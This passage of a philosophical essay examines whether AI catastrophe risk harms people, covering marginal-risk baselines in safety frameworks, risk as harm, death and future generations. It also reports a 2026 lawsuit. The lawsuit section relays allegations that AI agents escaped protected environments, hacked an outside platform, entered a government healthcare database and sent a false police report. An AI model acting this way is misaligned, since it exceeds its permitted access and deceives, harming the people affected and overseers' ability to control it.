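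Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and it would arise even if every company measured its marginal risk perfectly. A fixed baseline solves it, but can make a release look alarming when blocking it might achieve very little. This happens when a new company's model is more dangerous than those of 2023 but no more dangerous than one that anybody can already download. The fixed baseline is better for judging how dangerous the industry has become, and the moving one for judging what would change if one company held back. A regulator needs both, because it may have to limit a series of releases even when each adds little risk.

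### Is a competitor's model a fair baseline?

Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Williams and colleagues accept that comparisons can still be informative and that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they worry about using competitors as the baseline. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for comparison when an organisation replaces an existing process with AI. Often nobody knows how accurate either one is, because the outcomes come too late or the data are incomplete, but the organisation can still compare the two.

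A new model is much harder to compare with a competitor's model than with the company's own older models, which the company can test itself. The company may know little about a rival's safeguards, because the rival has commercial and security reasons to keep them secret. It may also overestimate what the rival's model can do if it relies on the rival's publicity. A company under pressure to release is likely to resolve these doubts in its own favour. Even a company's own models can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

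Even if a company establishes that a rival's safeguards are weaker, lowering its own leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination. An attacker might also use the best-known model, in which case safeguards on a popular product would still reduce misuse somewhat after a more dangerous rival had appeared.

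Accidents depend more directly on the number of users. If a model with weak safeguards has 100 million users and its bad health advice seriously harms one in a million, it harms 100 people. If a second company copies those safeguards and serves 100 million different users, its model will harm another 100 people, even though the first model already posed the same risk.

If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and become harder to contain. A careful estimate of marginal risk would include all these effects, so their objections about users and compounding apply more to careless estimates than to the idea of marginal risk. The objections are also a reason for companies to assume that a second unsafe model adds substantial risk until they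 have shown otherwise.

The strongest argument for the competitor baseline is that a company that pauses alone may not make anyone safer. That may well be true if its rivals are reckless and nearly as advanced. However, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, which implies that those risks are fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risks depend on the choices of developers and governments. If so, the risks from rivals are not entirely fixed either. A competitor might respond to a pause by speeding up, or a public pause might persuade a government to restrain both companies. Williams and Freund thought that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted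 others to act.

European transport regulation also uses a comparison, but a much stricter one. Its GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline is a good current system, whereas a competitor clause takes effect when another company's safeguards are weak. As Williams and colleagues remark, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

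GAMAB would stop the first of the ten releases, because it is 10% riskier than the model before it. A developer could make its models more capable only if its safeguards improved enough to offset the extra danger. But the rule suits trains better than AI models. A new train usually replaces an old one, while a new model often joins those already in use, so two models that each meet the standard can together pose almost twice the risk of one. Railways also have long accident records showing that the existing system is reasonably safe. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and if today's models are already too dangerous, requiring new models to be no worse would allow the danger to continue.

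## Is being exposed to a risk of catastrophe already a harm?

Companies write safety frameworks to limit risks before anyone gets hurt, but a framework doesn't settle whether people who live through such a risk unhurt have lost anything. Suppose the danger from the launch in Ana's case lasts a month instead of passing at once. Ana spends the month working, seeing friends and sleeping well, and then the danger ends. The developer may still have harmed her by exposing her to a chance of death.

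Philosophers call this a pure risk if the threatened harm never happens and the person exposed never learns of the danger. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who doesn't notice. Rowe thinks it matters whether Beth harmed Adam, partly because many people believe that wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they harm. Whether a risk is itself a harm also matters on the person-affecting view that Bostrom assumes, because on that view it is hard to say what was bad about Ana's month unless the risk itself was bad for her.

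### An interest in not being at risk

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that risk can be a harm. She follows Feinberg in treating harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, and holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Imposing such a risk therefore sets back that interest and lowers "the victim's baseline welfare" (quoted in Rowe). She also argues that, other things being equal, people want chances of benefit and don't want chances of harm, and that thwarting these preferences harms them. On this view, the launch harms Ana whether or not she survives the month, because she would rather not run a 5% chance of death.

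Stephen Perry disagrees, maintaining in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that risk is not harm in itself, though he allows that imposing it may be a wrong. Lex Loci (2013), a student law journal, summarises one of his arguments, which assumes that earlier causes determine everything that happens. Someone with full information could then tell from the outset which of the people exposed to a risk will suffer damage to their health. The risk has not set back the health of the others. Finkelstein replies that the argument is decisive only if injuries and deaths are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute.

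Her reply seems fair, because a person could have one interest in health and another in not being at risk. Rowe's case of Deadly Bingo tests whether the second interest is real. Beth points a loaded gun at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench. She connects the gun to a lottery machine that holds twenty balls and will fire the gun if ball 13 comes out. Adam's risk is one in twenty, the same as Ana's.

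Rowe argues that the harm to Adam could occur only while the balls are tumbling. When Beth sets up the machine, it is switched off, and once a ball comes out, Adam is either shot or safe. If a perfect predictor told a guardian of Adam's interests that ball 13 would not come out, the guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian should pay something to remove it.

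This argument works well against the idea that a probability does something to Adam while he sits there, but it is less convincing against Finkelstein's point about preferences. People can want things that make no difference to their experience, such as a faithful spouse, and Adam may want nobody to connect him to a lottery machine. A guardian who took that wish seriously might pay a little to honor it. Rowe also assumes, like his opponents, that there can be objective chances in a world where causes determine everything. If the balls moved truly at random, nobody could predict the draw.

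### Beth's blank cartridge

The dispute depends on what a 5% risk is. It could be a subjective probability, which is someone's degree of belief given their evidence, or an objective probability, which is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs. Finkelstein uses an objective notion based on relative frequency, which is how often a result would occur in a long series of similar trials.

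In another of Rowe's cases, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, believing that one of its six chambers holds a live round, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. On her evidence Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying, but in fact he has none. Rowe concludes that a merely subjective risk cannot harm anyone, because it exists only in the mind of the person imposing it.

The risk in Ana's case is more like the revolver than the bingo machine. There is no long series of superintelligence launches from which to calculate how often disaster occurs. The system's design may already determine whether it will kill everyone, just as the cartridge determines whether Beth's gun can kill Adam, and the developer may not understand the system well enough to tell. The 5% then reflects the developer's ignorance, and a perfect predictor would put the risk at 0 or 100%. There may also be some real chance involved,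 because the outcome could depend on later accidents, such as who steals the system. If Rowe is right, the launch harms people only by killing them, so launching a system that is in fact safe harms nobody, however reckless the launch was.

Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm. But it can still be right to judge a developer by a probability that exists only relative to evidence. Perry argues that moral considerations determine which assumptions we should use in estimating a risk. A developer should not, for example, be able to reduce the risk it imposes by refusing to run tests. Objective risk would be a poor guide anyway because, as Rowe points out, people making decisions usually can't find out what it is.

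### Traps on the path

John Oberdiek, another philosopher of law, holds that the harm is a loss of options. He takes from Joseph Raz the idea that people can plan their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely, even if he never meant to. Oberdiek holds that imposing a risk can close off safe options in the same way, and so set back people's interest in autonomy without physically injuring them.

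Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, but this is open to an objection. If Beth's gun holds a blank cartridge and she reasonably believes it is dangerous, her belief does not make Adam's bench any less safe. Rowe argues that a trap makes a path unsafe, while an estimate of probability cannot. If Adam saw the gun, he would no doubt leave the bench, but the fear and inconvenience would be further harms, caused by his awareness of the risk.

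The analogy also fits awkwardly when the risk is to everyone. Adam can take another path, but Ana faces the same 5% risk whatever she does that month. If "safe" means free of serious danger, she has lost every safe option she had, which seems to overstate a 5% risk. If it means no more dangerous than the alternatives, she has lost none, which seems to leave the risk out entirely.

The launch may also give Ana options she would otherwise never have had, such as starting a new career at 80. As Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maria Paola Ferretti objects to risks because they reduce a person's overall freedom, meaning the set of options open to them. On a view like hers, a launch that removed some options and added many more might leave Ana freer overall.

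### Wronged but unhurt

Maheshwari and Nyholm begin with two disputes. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, protested against trials of Google's self-driving cars, one of which had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a couple named O'Polka. In March 2020, janitors in San Francisco complained that their employers had sent them to clean offices without telling them that people with Covid had used them. Amazon, meanwhile, had taken great care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. Ms Carrion, who had a similar experience at Citigroup, said she would have skipped her shift had she known.

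None of the Chandler protesters was hurt, and Ms Carrion did not catch the virus. But a self-driving car killed a woman in Tempe, also in Arizona, and some janitors at other Amazon sites fell seriously ill. Maheshwari and Nyholm expect most people to agree that the companies wronged the protesters and Ms Carrion too.

That doesn't show that the lucky ones suffered harm. Whether a risk harms people depends on how their lives go, and whether it wrongs them depends on how someone treats them. Bowen (2022) argues in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases. Either way, its moral importance must come mostly from something else. Rowe agrees that imposing a risk can be wrong without causing harm, and says that Beth wrongs Adam even if the gun holds a blank. But he thinks the wrong is less serious because the risk is not also a harm.

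Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, tries to derive the harm of being exposed to a risk from the wrong of imposing it. She argues that people have an interest in dignity, and that some ways of imposing risk set back this interest by denying the moral status of those exposed. Rowe answers that Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much when her gun cannot hurt him, so any harm comes from her behaviour and not from the probability of injury. Placani's argument is also limited to people who impose a risk in order to bring about harm. She sets aside cases like Martin's, who puts obstacles on a drag-race course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. AI developers are in Martin's position, since they accept a danger for the sake of something else they want.

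Maheshwari and Nyholm's complaint is about domination. The companies decided how safe other people would be, without any proper check on their power, and those people could do little to avoid or contest the decision. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare those people to a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm call domination a moral harm, but it consists in a person's standing relative to someone else, so comparing Ana's well-being before and after the launch, or with and without it, would not reveal this harm.

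One advantage of the domination account for frontier AI is that it applies whether the risk is 5%, 1% or unknown. But a strict regulator could remove the domination and still approve the launch. Ana's chance of dying might then still be 5%, and she would surely still have a complaint.

A risk can also harm people in a simpler way, through its effects. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that a risk itself makes someone's life worse from the claim that it has harmful consequences. If Ana reads about the launch, she may lose sleep, put off having children or spend her savings on a bunker. Those losses are harms on both the counterfactual and the historical test. But they come from believing there is a risk, so a false rumour could cause them too. A developer could also prevent most of them by keeping the risk secret, which is what the janitors'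 employers did and what the janitors complained about.

### Adding up Ana's interests

On either test, the exposure itself can be a harm only if Ana's prospect counts as part of her condition. Suppose it does, as Finkelstein holds. On the day before the launch, when nobody expected one, Ana had 40 years to look forward to, and she would also have had 40 if the launch had not gone ahead. She now has 57, so her total prospect is 17 years better on both tests.

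If we look only at her interest in not being killed suddenly, the launch makes her worse off by both baselines. It gives her a 5% chance of dying within the month, which she did not face before and would not otherwise have faced. The two baselines give the same answer in each case, so whether the launch harms her depends on whether we may weigh her extra years against the danger.

Feinberg would allow it, while Perry would not, because he requires only an adverse effect on "one of B's interests". But Perry also denies that risk is harm, so he would not say the exposure harms Ana.

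| | Gains and losses added up | Interests kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk can be a harm | No harm: 57 years against 40 | Harm: a new 5% chance of sudden death |
| Risk cannot be a harm | No harm from exposure alone | No harm from exposure alone (Perry) |

Critics who say that a launch harms everyone from the first day therefore need two contested premises and a way of telling interests apart. Bodily integrity and property are clearly different interests, but a 5% chance of sudden death and a 95% chance of 60 more years both concern how long Ana stays alive. If they belong to a single interest in survival, the extra years might offset the danger even for someone who assesses harm to each interest separately.

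If we treat them as separate, the surgeon in Bostrom's analogy harms the heart patient just by operating, because surgery carries a risk of immediate death. The benefit may justify that harm, as it may for the rescuer who breaks a person's arm, so the conclusion isn't absurd. But it means a developer could admit to harming Ana and still argue that it did the right thing.

Developers who deny that a risk of death harms Ana before it kills her must also deny that a chance of extra years benefits her before she lives them. They can't consistently tell her during that month that she has lost nothing so far but has already gained 17 years.

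### People who are already in danger

Placani defines risking harm to someone as making harm to them more likely. She notes that this requires a baseline and cites Perry's discussion of the counterfactual and historical tests. For Ana, either baseline may already include some danger.

Suppose Ana already has a probability b of being killed by another AI system, and the risk from the new launch is independent of that one. The launch then raises her total risk by 5 × (1 − b) percentage points. That is 5 points if b is zero, 4 if it is 20%, and 2.5 if it is 50%. Because a person can die only once, each new threat adds less to the total the more dangerous the world already is. Judging a launch by the risk it adds therefore treats developers who launch later more leniently than they deserve.

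On the historical account, both people were responsible in the case of the two fires, but that account does not remove this discount. Suppose somebody has already laid a trap on Adam's path when Beth adds hers. The path was unsafe before she came and would have been unsafe without her, so on either baseline she has not deprived Adam of a safe option. If he steps in her trap, she has certainly harmed him, but until then she is excused because the path was already unsafe.

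Rahul Kumar's contractualist view, which Maheshwari and Nyholm describe, avoids this result by asking what people are entitled to expect. A pedestrian is entitled to expect every driver to keep the risk within acceptable limits. If the town fills up with drunk drivers, she is in more danger, but she is still entitled to the same care from each of them. This view applies a moralised baseline to risk, and other people's bad conduct does not lower that baseline.

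A moralised baseline also deals better with ordinary driving. Even careful drivers slightly increase the danger to pedestrians, so if every risk is a harm, they harm everyone they pass. Placani avoids this conclusion by considering only non-trivial increases in risk. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, explains that people may drive only if they observe certain duties of care, such as getting proper training and adjusting to bad weather. If they do, the small remaining risk is permissible. Frontier AI has no equally settled duties of care, and Placani adds that some communities tolerate much more risk than others. We can't use a moralised baseline to judge whether a 5% risk to everyone is within acceptable limits until we have decided what those limits are.

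### The nonprofits' lawsuit in California

A California court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the development or deployment of more capable systems and to stop AI systems from autonomously researching such systems.

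In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits rely on events that have already taken place as well as on the risk of catastrophe. They allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked an outside platform. They also describe an agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then warn of the deaths of "literally every human being on the planet" and cite statements by the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

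The nonprofits claim a more modest injury to themselves. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from advancing models. This matters because California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have themselves lost money or property. The nonprofits also accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Their public nuisance claim refers to both past incidents and potential future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

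The diverted resources, like Ana's bunker, are a consequence of the risk. If the allegation is true, the groups have less to spend on other work than they had before, and less than they would otherwise have had, so they can plead a loss on either baseline without proving that exposure is itself a harm. The companies may answer that the groups chose to spend the money, and that responding to new dangers is what advocacy groups are for. The loss is also tiny compared with the catastrophe the groups want to prevent.

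The nonprofits treat the risk itself mainly as a wrong. One of the five practices they call unlawful is deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains. They ask for an order about future conduct, which is easier to base on a danger than a claim for damages would be. Courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, as Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm*. (This is Ronen Perry, not Stephen.)

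Other plaintiffs have also relied on past losses. Florida and a group of eight states allege that ChatGPT has harmed its users, and ask courts to restrict OpenAI's future models as well. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General announced a separate suit against OpenAI on 15 November and said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". Money spent on better computer security is a loss even if no attack ever comes.

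Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' allegations and no defendant had filed a response. If a judge decides that the groups' own spending does not count as an injury, the case could fail without any finding on how dangerous the companies' systems are.

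## Can either baseline account for death, extinction and people not yet born?

The nonprofits' complaint warns of the deaths of everyone on Earth. Whether that would harm anybody is a real question under either baseline, because each compares two conditions of the same person, and people affected by an AI catastrophe often lack one of them. The dead have no later condition, at least if death is the end. People born after a launch had no condition before it, and many of them would never have existed without it, so they have no counterfactual condition either.

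### What Ana loses by dying

Suppose the launch fails and kills Ana instantly. On the historical test, this harms her only if she is worse off dead than she was alive. Rabenberg explains why that is hard to defend. We can compare Ana before and after someone steals her bicycle because she goes on existing without it, but she can't go on existing without her life. Epicurus concluded that death should not concern us, since it has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has.

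A defender of the historical test can reply that the dead have a well-being of zero. Ben Bradley supports this idea by comparing two possible futures for a woman named Sue. In one, she dies on a certain day. In the other, she falls into a coma that day, stays at zero well-being for ten years and then dies. Sue has no reason to prefer either future, and Bradley thinks this is because her well-being from that day on is the same in both. Rabenberg's simpler explanation is that Sue's life as a whole goes equally well either way.

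Even if Bradley is right, a purely historical comparison can't show how bad Ana's death is. Unruh's simple measure multiplies the fall in well-being by the time it lasts, and a fall to zero would last for ever, so the deaths of a child and a ninety-year-old would both be infinitely bad. To avoid this, we have to stop counting at the date when the person would otherwise have died, and that date comes from the counterfactual baseline.

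Other philosophers place the harm before death. If Sue wants to write a novel at 40 but will die at 35, her wish is already doomed, and perhaps she is already worse off for that. Rabenberg objects that, by the same reasoning, she would be worse off today because she will cut her finger tomorrow. On this view, a baby with no plans would also lose nothing by dying.

The remaining option is to call death a special case, as Shiffrin and Judith Jarvis Thomson both suggest, though they defend quite different accounts of harm. This is fairly defensible, because few accounts of harm cover death without some exception. Rabenberg is open to the view that death is not a harm at all, but a theory with that result would be of little use for discussing extinction.

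The counterfactual test is easier to apply to death, because it can compare whole lives. The philosopher John Broome compares the life a person had with the longer life they would have had. By that comparison, the launch deprived Ana of the 40 more years she would have had without it, and the flaw that made it fail deprived her of the 60 she would have had if it had worked. Neither comparison requires her to be in any condition after her death.

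Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, agrees that death harms people by depriving them of good years, but argues that the counterfactual test measures the loss wrongly. In his main case, an army captures Joseph's town and threatens to torture everyone for life unless the townspeople execute someone and leave the body outside the walls by midnight. They hold a lottery, Joseph loses, and they give him enough poison to kill an elephant. He dies in agony. The test measures the harm of his death by comparing it with what would have happened if he had not died. Most likely, someone else would have lost the lottery. But then Joseph would also have escaped the pain of the poison, so the test wrongly counts that pain as part of the harm of his death. If we imagine instead that he took the poison and survived, the army has no body and tortures him along with everyone else, so the test counts his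 death as a benefit to him.

Ignoring everything before the death doesn't solve the problem. In another case, a medical student named Ina catches a fatal disease by drinking from the wrong glass. The disease makes her miss the exams that would have made her the youngest doctor ever, and later it kills her. If she had not died, she would probably never have caught it, and would have enjoyed the rewards of passing. The test therefore counts the loss of those rewards as a harm done by her death, although she had already lost them because of the disease. Pitcovski proposes that an event harms someone to the extent that bad things happen to them, or good things fail to happen, because of it. Ina's death explains why she had no later years, but not why she missed the exams.

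The same difficulty would arise if an AI system cut off food and power for a month before killing Ana. If she had not died on the last day, the most likely reason might be that the disaster never began, and the month of hunger would then count towards the harm of her death. This matters little for judging the developer, because launching the system caused both the hunger and the death. Pitcovski's cases are a more serious problem for the counterfactual account as a general theory than for its use here.

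### Born into a damaged world

Now suppose the launch fails less completely. The system kills many people and its factories pollute the air for a century. Ana survives and moves to a resettlement town, where she meets a man she would not otherwise have met. Their son Leo is born with damaged lungs. His life is often painful but well worth living.

Leo was never better off, so on the historical test he suffered no harm at birth. He suffered none on the counterfactual test either, because without the launch he would not have existed. Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, explains why this holds whether or not we can compare existing with never existing. If we can, a life worth living is better than never existing. If we can't, the launch left Leo neither better nor worse off.

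In Derek Parfit's best-known version of the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes, a community uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for about two centuries, and then their descendants live much worse. But the policy also changes who has children and when. Even a brief delay in conception can lead to a different child, because a different egg or sperm makes a different person. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Superintelligence would probably change daily life at least as much as they did, and after a few generations there might be nobody alive who would have existed without it.

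The philosopher David Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong, provided that the later lives are worth living and nobody else suffers. On this view, an AI developer could pollute the air for centuries without wronging anyone born into it. Most people would rather give up the counterfactual test. They might say instead that "the next generation" is worse off, since the children born after the launch are less healthy than the children who would otherwise have been born. But that compares different people, and Parfit saw no familiar moral principle by which the comparison would support a complaint on Leo's behalf.

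The historical test does better with harms that come later in life. Suppose Leo's sister Mia is born healthy but falls ill at ten from breathing fumes from one of the old factories. She is worse off than she was before, and the launch is one of the causes, so the causal historical account can imply that the developer harmed her. On the counterfactual test, the fumes harmed Mia but the launch did not, because without the launch she would never have been born. Hanser's *Harming and Procreating* makes a similar point about people who choose a risky energy policy. They can harm future people who are injured by radiation, if harming someone means standing in the right relation to a harm that person suffers. Hanser then asks whether the same account could cover parents who conceive a child with a disability, which is closer to Leo's case.

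### When a bad state is enough

The non-comparative account does cover Leo, since damaged lungs are bad for him whatever the alternative. On Harman's version, a person harms someone if they cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She imagines lax rules on nuclear waste that make life easier now but give people cancer several hundred years later. The rules also affect who has which job and who meets whom, so the people with cancer would not otherwise have existed. Harman holds that the policy still harms them, and that this is a strong reason against it.

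Harman argues that giving those people lives worth living can't justify the policy's harm to them if a safer policy would have given similar lives to others. Leo's good years would not excuse a reckless launch, because other children would have been born after a careful one. Harman does think it somewhat worse to harm people who would have existed anyway, since that also deprives them of a life without the illness. If the pollution damages Ana's lungs as badly as Leo's, it harms her more.

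The professor who loses a few points of IQ remains a problem for the non-comparative account, and Rabenberg has a harder case for Shiffrin's will-based version. A brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence but also gives her average ambitions, so her condition doesn't clash with her will. She still seems to have been harmed. If an AI disaster halves a rich survivor's income but leaves her comfortable, her loss isn't a harm on the non-comparative account either.

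It can also find harm where there is none. In another of Rabenberg's cases, a wizard replaces your torn-off arm with a new one that often goes numb and hurts when you raise it. The wizard has put you in a bad state but has hardly harmed you. Harman discusses an eye surgeon who reduces a patient's severe impairment to a milder one. She says the surgeon causes the milder impairment but doesn't cause the patient to be visually impaired, since he already was. But an angry man who hits someone with a broken bottle and makes his poor sight worse doesn't cause him to be visually impaired either. Harman therefore adds that people also harm someone by worsening a bad condition, or by causing a bad state "rather than" a better one. These additions bring a comparison back into the account.

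Shiffrin objects instead that Harman defines bad states by reference to health, although many harms leave people's health intact. A child born under a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone might be healthy, for example. Shiffrin's own account, which ties harm to the thwarting of a person's will, can explain how that child is harmed, but it may fail if the regime also makes people content. Rabenberg points out that breaking the arm of a man too depressed to want anything harms him without thwarting his will.

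Rabenberg also argues that being harmed is something that happens to a person. Leo didn't exist beforehand, so his birth didn't happen to him and can't have harmed him. On this view, we should object to the launch because it made the world worse, even if it made no one born later worse off.

### Unruh's hybrid formula

Unruh's hybrid account accepts both kinds of harm. If W is a person's welfare, T a threshold and C a baseline for comparison, the person suffers harm if and only if

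W < T or W < C

In the version Unruh defends, T is the neutral point below which things are bad for someone, and C is how well off they were before. The rich survivor has fallen below C, and Leo is below T because of his lungs. The threshold has to apply to each part of a person's life separately. Shiffrin notes that a threshold for overall welfare would not count a billionaire's broken leg as a harm. It would not count the condition of Leo's lungs either, because his life as a whole is good.

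One objection is that the formula just joins two theories with an "or". Unruh replies that in both cases something adversely affects the person's actual welfare. This reply is convincing for the survivor but less so for Leo, whose welfare was never higher.

Unruh warns against adding the two kinds of harm together. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Subtracting Ann's loss of 10 from her current welfare of 5 gives −5, which would make her condition as bad as Bob's, although her life is good and his is not. The formula therefore gives no single total for a disaster that impoverishes some people and leaves others ill from birth.

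It also has the same difficulty with death. Ana has no pain or illness once she is dead, and her well-being is lower than before only if the dead have a well-being of zero. Making C counterfactual would account for her lost years, but it would also bring back the problems with rival developers and missed benefits.

| Account | Survivors who lose wealth but stay comfortable | People killed | People born ill who would not otherwise have existed | People never born |
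|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | harm | harm | no harm from the launch | no harm |
| Historical | harm | harm if the dead are at zero, or as a special case | harm only if they later get worse | no harm |
| Non-comparative | no harm | harm if death counts as a bad state | harm | no harm |
| Unruh's hybrid | harm | harm if the dead are at zero, or as a special case | harm | no harm |

### People who never exist

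If the launch kills everyone, Leo and Mia are never born. They might have had good lives, but the launch doesn't leave them worse off, because they never exist. If failing to create people harmed them, a couple who stopped at two children would be harming all the others they could have had. Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expresses this idea by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

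If one launch killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people and another killed everyone, the second would kill 80 million more people and so do slightly more harm. Parfit thought the difference was far greater, because extinction also prevents everyone who could have lived later from existing. Anyone who agrees with him needs a reason other than harm to the people who never exist.

One possible reason comes from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. This explains why extinction would be so bad, and why it would have been better for a healthier child to be born in Leo's place. But it also implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If happy digital minds are possible, the total view could even favour a launch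 that killed everyone and replaced them with a larger number of such minds, an outcome that few people who fear extinction would welcome.

Some philosophers give weight both to total well-being and to what happens to particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they have not yet explained in enough detail how to balance the two. The balance matters for AI because giving even a little weight to future generations can make the best launch date years later.

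Humanity could go extinct without anyone being killed. Suppose the launch succeeds, Ana gets her 60 years, and over the following centuries people come to prefer the company of AI systems and freely stop having children. On all four accounts, this harms no one, except through any loneliness in the last generation. Some people would still think it a terrible end for humanity, and others would not mind it. Both groups can object to a launch that kills 8 billion people, because that objection doesn't depend on their views on future generations.

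## Who has to justify the risk, and to whom?

If a launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to ask the developer for its reasons. Anyone who wants those reasons has to ask before the launch and explain why the developer owes them an answer. The developer may reply that the people who want to stop it should explain themselves instead. Each side tends to argue that the other would be harming people.

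### From harm to a duty to give reasons

The argument from harm to a burden of justification has four steps. If someone ends up worse off than the baseline, they have suffered harm. If another person's act caused this, that person has harmed them. Everyone has a moral reason not to harm others, so the person who acted needs a stronger reason for acting. If they have none, they have wronged the victim, and they should have checked whether they had such a reason before they acted.

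All four steps hold for Ann, who had no reason to throw a stone at Bob. In other cases a step can fail, usually one near the end. The rescuer who has to break someone's arm harms them, at least in Perry's and Shiffrin's view, but has an excellent reason. Rabenberg thinks all political systems, including those that redistribute wealth, necessarily involve harms, and that these harms may be justifiable. So proving that a developer or a government harms people doesn't settle whether it should go ahead.

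Harm can also come without any violation of rights, as Perry says of a man who innocently sends a beauty contestant to the wrong city. If she demands an explanation, he need only say that he made an honest mistake. A developer might give the same answer if its model did damage that nobody could have foreseen. It could hardly do so after a catastrophe, because so many people, including some of the companies' own leaders, have warned of one.

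Consenting to a harm removes a person's grounds for complaint, but Perry thinks the person is normally still harmed. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fight is injured just as Bob is, but he agreed to fight, so he can't demand that his opponent justify the punch.

In other cases, someone is wronged but not harmed. Perry holds that someone who breaks a contract can violate the other party's right to an expected gain without harming them. Rabenberg also thinks wrong and harm can differ. In his view, the billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers the same harm whether she misplaces the money or a thief takes it, but only the thief wrongs her. The thief owes her an explanation because he stole from her, however little she misses the money. A developer that risks Ana's life may likewise owe her an explanation even if it never harms her.

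### Four cases

Suppose, though, that harm creates the burden of justification. The table applies the two tests to four versions of Ana's case. In the last version, the developer's system kills everyone, but a rival was about to launch a system that would have killed them on the same day.

| What happens | Counterfactual test | Causal historical test |
|---|---|---|
| The launch ends in catastrophe | The developer harms everyone it kills and must answer to them | The same, if death leaves people worse off than before |
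| The launch succeeds | The developer harms nobody and has no harm to answer for | The same |
| A government holds AI back | The government harms everyone who would have lived longer and must answer to them | The government harms none of them and has no harm to answer for |
| The launch ends in catastrophe, but a rival would have launched anyway | The developer harms nobody and has no harm to answer for | The developer harms everyone it kills and must answer to them |

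(The second row is simplified. A successful launch would probably cost some people their livelihoods, and both tests can count those people as harmed.)

The tests disagree only in the last two cases, and those are the ones people argue about. A developer's defenders say that delay would lead to deaths or that somebody else would build the system anyway, and both arguments depend on the counterfactual test. Hardly anyone defends a developer by saying that extinction would harm nobody.

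The two arguments also conflict. If a rival would launch at an 8% risk regardless, stopping this developer takes only 1.8 expected years from Ana, because she would still get most of the benefit from the rival. Stopping it takes 17 years from her only if nobody else launches. So a developer that says it is replaceable can't also claim that all the cures depend on it, though it can still object to a ban that stops everyone.

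Even on the historical test, a government that imposes a ban would have to justify it to the developer. Perry counts the loss of an option as a setback to a person's autonomy, and the developer can no longer launch a system that it could have launched the day before. Ana loses far more by the counterfactual test, but on the historical test she would have no complaint based on harm.

The table is also less helpful before the launch than after it, because nobody yet knows whether the first row or the second will come true. If the first does, the people the developer must answer to will be dead. The developer therefore has to justify the combination of a small chance of killing Ana and a large chance of giving her more years.

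### Gold from a balloon

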